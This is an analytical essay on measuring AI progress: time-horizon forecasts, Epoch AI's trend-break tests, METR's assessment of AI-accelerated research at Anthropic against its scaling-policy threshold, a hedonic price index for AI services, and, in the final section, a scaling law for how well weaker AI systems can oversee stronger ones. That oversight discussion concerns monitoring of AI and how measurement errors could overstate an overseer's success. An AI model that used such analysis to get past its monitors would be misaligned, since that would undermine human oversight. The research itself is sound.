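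| Each doubling shorter than the last by | Time to a 4,000-hour horizon | Time to an unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 months | Never |
| 5% | 21 months | 72 months |
| 10% | 18 months | 36 months |
| 15% | 16 months | 24 months |

In the last row, the horizon becomes infinite at about the time when steady growth would first reach 4,000 hours.

By comparison, errors in METR's human times have a limited effect on the forecast. The 2.3-fold timing error that ErnestScribbler considered amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the steady rate. In the same reanalysis, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, and the changes in doubling time shift this forecast by at most about two and a half months. The assumption that doublings get shorter matters more than either and is harder to check, because a scale with uneven units can make steady progress look like it is speeding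 up.

Commentators reached opposite conclusions about *AI 2027* in November 2026. Naam thinks it greatly overestimates the length of tasks AI can do in real work. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Naam was looking at the tasks that agents complete alone at OpenAI and Google, while thezvi was looking at the speed of research at Anthropic. Both can be right if AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. A forecaster who infers the speed of research from time horizons therefore also needs evidence that the two are linked, which more accurate horizons wouldn't provide.

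### Epoch AI's test for a break in 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability to test whether progress had sped up. The slowest-growing curve was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test.

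| Measure | How Epoch AI built it | Break in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Scores on many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's 50% horizon | Logarithm of the published horizons | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Item response model of single questions from several tests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Similar model, corrected for guessing and for questions with a maximum below 100% | No |

Across the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

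Two straight lines describe one speed-up, after which growth is steady again. This result therefore doesn't by itself support forecasts in which each doubling takes less time than the last, but it doesn't rule them out. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single result, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, would change which curve did best. Several accelerating curves remained close to the top, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

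Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting systems or only the main numbered releases. The conclusions held, but all four versions keep the units of the underlying scales, so they don't test Lewis's objection that those units may be uneven. The WeirdML V2 index is more helpful because it uses the same kind of logistic model as the mathematics index and shows no break, so the model doesn't produce one automatically. This evidence is weak because the WeirdML record is so short.

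The three measures that agree are not fully independent, because the mathematics index and the ECI both use FrontierMath. Epoch AI also ran the analysis a month before it announced that many FrontierMath problems contained errors. Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong systems more than those of weak ones, so the uncorrected problems would probably have hidden part of a speed-up rather than created one. A model that estimates a slope for each question also gives less weight to questions that strong and weak systems fail equally often.

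### Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one

Anthropic has made a rate of progress part of its safety rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
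- The cause is plausibly the automation of research by AI, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that by the time Anthropic crosses this line, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. If the measured rate is too low, those protections could come too late.

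METR assessed the rate from inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it. The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained AECI points at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

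The threshold of 2 lies inside that interval. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Anthropic's rule, as Cotra summarises it, doesn't specify how certain the company must be. If the whole interval had to lie above 2, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5, assuming the same relative precision. Anthropic would already have crossed the threshold on this evidence if only the upper end had to exceed 2.

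METR also considered other evidence and judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

### Why a ratio of rates needs even units

The rule divides the points gained per year now by the points gained per year before. The scale's zero and unit don't affect this ratio, so Anthropic's choice of anchors doesn't either. But the earlier and later gains come from different parts of the scale, so a point has to represent the same amount of progress in both.

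dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the slope of METR's later trend as 29 AECI points a year. At a ratio of 1.9, the earlier slope was about 15. Suppose that in the upper part of the scale, models gain 12 points for progress that would have earned 10 points lower down. The 29 points are then worth only 24 of the earlier ones, and the ratio falls to 1.6. If they instead gain 10 points for progress that would have earned 12, the ratio rises to 2.3. An error of about 5% in the spacing is enough to move 1.9 to 2. The index would need far more evenly spaced units than anyone has yet demonstrated for a scale of this kind.

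The estimate also depends on which models are in the data. Anthropic's earlier technical card for Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to the inclusion of models Anthropic has not released. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Across METR's alternative analyses, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

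The choice of benchmarks may matter too. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. If so, Anthropic could cross the threshold on one index but not the other. Todd would then watch Anthropic's index most closely, because programming matters more for automating research.

The estimated speed-up also depends on when the faster trend starts. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic published estimates that ran up to Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio was 1.86 if the faster trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it started with Claude Opus 4.6, because the later trend then covered little more than one large jump. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this also matched the points quite well. dprkay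 thinks METR has ruled out a jump without a change in slope. But if part of the past year's gain was a single jump, 1.9 overstates how fast Anthropic can expect to keep improving.

The rule also compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate in the past rather than the average. METR's comparison period includes the break that Epoch AI found in 2024. If progress was twice as fast in the second half of that period as in the first, the faster half would be a third above the period's average, and the ratio would be 1.4 instead of 1.9. Anthropic's models, however, had followed a nearly straight line on the company's own index before Mythos Preview. But Infobae reports that METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look faster by comparison.

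### The evidence beyond the index

METR had evidence other than AECI. The Indian Express quotes METR's finding that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster employees don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

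Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a large effect on individual researchers is what we should expect. Her reasoning has two steps:

1. Capability grows through computing power and through better software. If each supplied half of past growth, and computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Better software requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the effect of labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in software, which is a factor of nine.

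Cotra allows for other shares and estimates that the required increase in labour was four- to ninefold at the start of the acceleration. She thinks it may now be about tenfold, because discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. A tenfold increase fits the employees' answers surprisingly well.

This calculation greatly magnifies any error in the scale. With equal shares, a ratio r on the index implies that labour became (2r − 1)² times as effective. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for r therefore becomes a range of 4 to 21. The employees' estimate of 12 lies inside this range, but the range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence.

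The public can't check most of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

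An outsider can therefore reanalyse the published chart, as dprkay did, but can't recompute the index or judge the redacted evidence. The redactions also somewhat weaken the objection about uneven units. METR's conclusion doesn't depend only on AECI, so a flaw in AECI wouldn't necessarily overturn it, but only METR and Anthropic can tell how much the conclusion would change.

### Anthropic's earlier finding

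Three months earlier, Anthropic had concluded that it was still below the threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. No measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the public learned only that the factor was below 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown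 calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so models can cross it while the risk is still low. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

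Cotra reports that Anthropic has since written in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks the company has already met it. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands. If that report gives a single ratio, readers will need to know the comparison period, the starting date of the faster trend and the models included, since each can change whether the ratio meets the threshold.

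### A price index for AI services

Economists face a similar problem when they ask how fast AI is getting cheaper. A matched-model index follows the price of each AI system from month to month. It misses the gain when a company launches a better system at the price of the old one. A hedonic index corrects for quality by estimating how prices rise with capability:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

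The month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, applies this method to 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. In the November 2026 revision, the average price of the systems on sale rose by 0.07 log points a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Their gain in capability was worth 0.58 log points a year, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 log points a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. The matched-model index fell by only about 7%.

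Ten anchor benchmarks link older systems to newer ones on the capability scale, because each has enough scores from systems released before and after July 2024. Zhu sets the difficulty of one anchor, GPQA Diamond, to 0 and its slope to 1, fits the other nine, and then holds all ten fixed while fitting the remaining benchmarks. This prevents new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any defect in the anchors affects every other value. Developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

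Zhu therefore audited the anchors with preregistered tests. The main test compared systems released before each benchmark became public with those released after, since only the later ones could have trained on it. This test was useless for seven of the ten anchors because nearly all the systems were released after them. A second test checked whether systems with the same estimated capability but from different years scored differently on an anchor. They did on six of the nine anchors the test could cover. Leaked questions could cause this, but systems from different years also differ in other ways.

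Refitting the scale without those six anchors hardly changed the order of the AI systems (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the price index a great deal. The table gives the yearly fall in the logarithm of the quality-adjusted price, with 95% intervals, under three ways of handling the error in measured capability.

| Treatment of the error | All ten anchors | Without the six flagged anchors |
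|---|---|---|
| Random draws of plausible capabilities (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The reason is the spacing of the scale. With all ten anchors and the estimates treated as exact, an AI system one standard deviation more capable typically costs 2.7 times as much. Without the six anchors, it costs 1.6 times as much. If a company launches a system one standard deviation better than its old one at the same price, the index records a price cut of 63% in the first case and 38% in the second. Both scales rank the two systems identically, so checking only the rankings would have missed the problem.

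The audit also found that the typical standard error falls from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of systems to 0.084 for the strongest, because developers and leaderboards test leading systems on more benchmarks. Zhu had expected the strongest systems to be the hardest to measure, because they saturate the benchmarks. The standard errors cover only the uncertainty the model can estimate, so they don't include the effect of leaked questions.

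The most robust conclusion is that quality-adjusted prices fell faster than the matched-model index shows. Under all three treatments and with both sets of anchors, the central estimates have them falling 4.7 to 12.3 times as fast. The evidence is weaker without the six flagged anchors, because the interval for the difference between the two indices then includes zero under every treatment. The size of the fall is much less certain, with central estimates from 29% to 59% a year. Nearly all of the fall came in 2025, and the pre-specified index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

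Zhu withdrew other conclusions from the first version, published in August. That version put the fall at 0.73 a year, but it included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live pages instead of archived ones. The 203 systems priced in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so the drop in the index came from the change of source. Zhu also withdrew a result about the price per completed task, which relied on counts of the text each system produces per task. Another company had measured those counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied them to all earlier months.

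### A scaling law for oversight

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) examines how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. It models oversight as a game between the two and relates each system's rating in the game to its general Elo rating. In this model, the game rating is flat for systems too weak to play, rises linearly with general Elo, then levels off once further ability brings no advantage.

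The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where people compare two AI systems' answers and choose the better one. A lead of 400 points means people are expected to prefer the higher-rated system's answer about 91% of the time. Elo ratings therefore have a definite unit, but it measures preference rather than the ability to supervise or deceive. Preference and ability are only partly correlated. Across 69 systems, Zhu found a rank correlation of 0.70 between LMArena's ranking and capability estimated from benchmarks.

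Suppose one point of general rating really adds one point in the game. Above a certain level, though, developers learn to make their systems write answers that people like, and the systems gain 150 rating points for every 100 points' worth of ability. In that range, the fitted line would rise by only 0.67 game points per rating point. On a chart, this bend could look like the start of the upper plateau, even though the systems were still getting better at the game.

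The error matters when someone uses the fitted law to predict results for other systems. If the stronger system is 400 points ahead in the game, the overseer wins about 9% of the time. An analyst who applied the slope of 0.67 to two systems with an uninflated 400-point gap in their general ratings would predict a 267-point gap in the game and an 18% success rate, twice the true figure. If both systems came from the inflated range, their general ratings would be 600 points apart, and the same slope would give the correct gap of 400. An uneven rating therefore does the most harm when analysts extend the law to systems stronger than the ones used to fit it.
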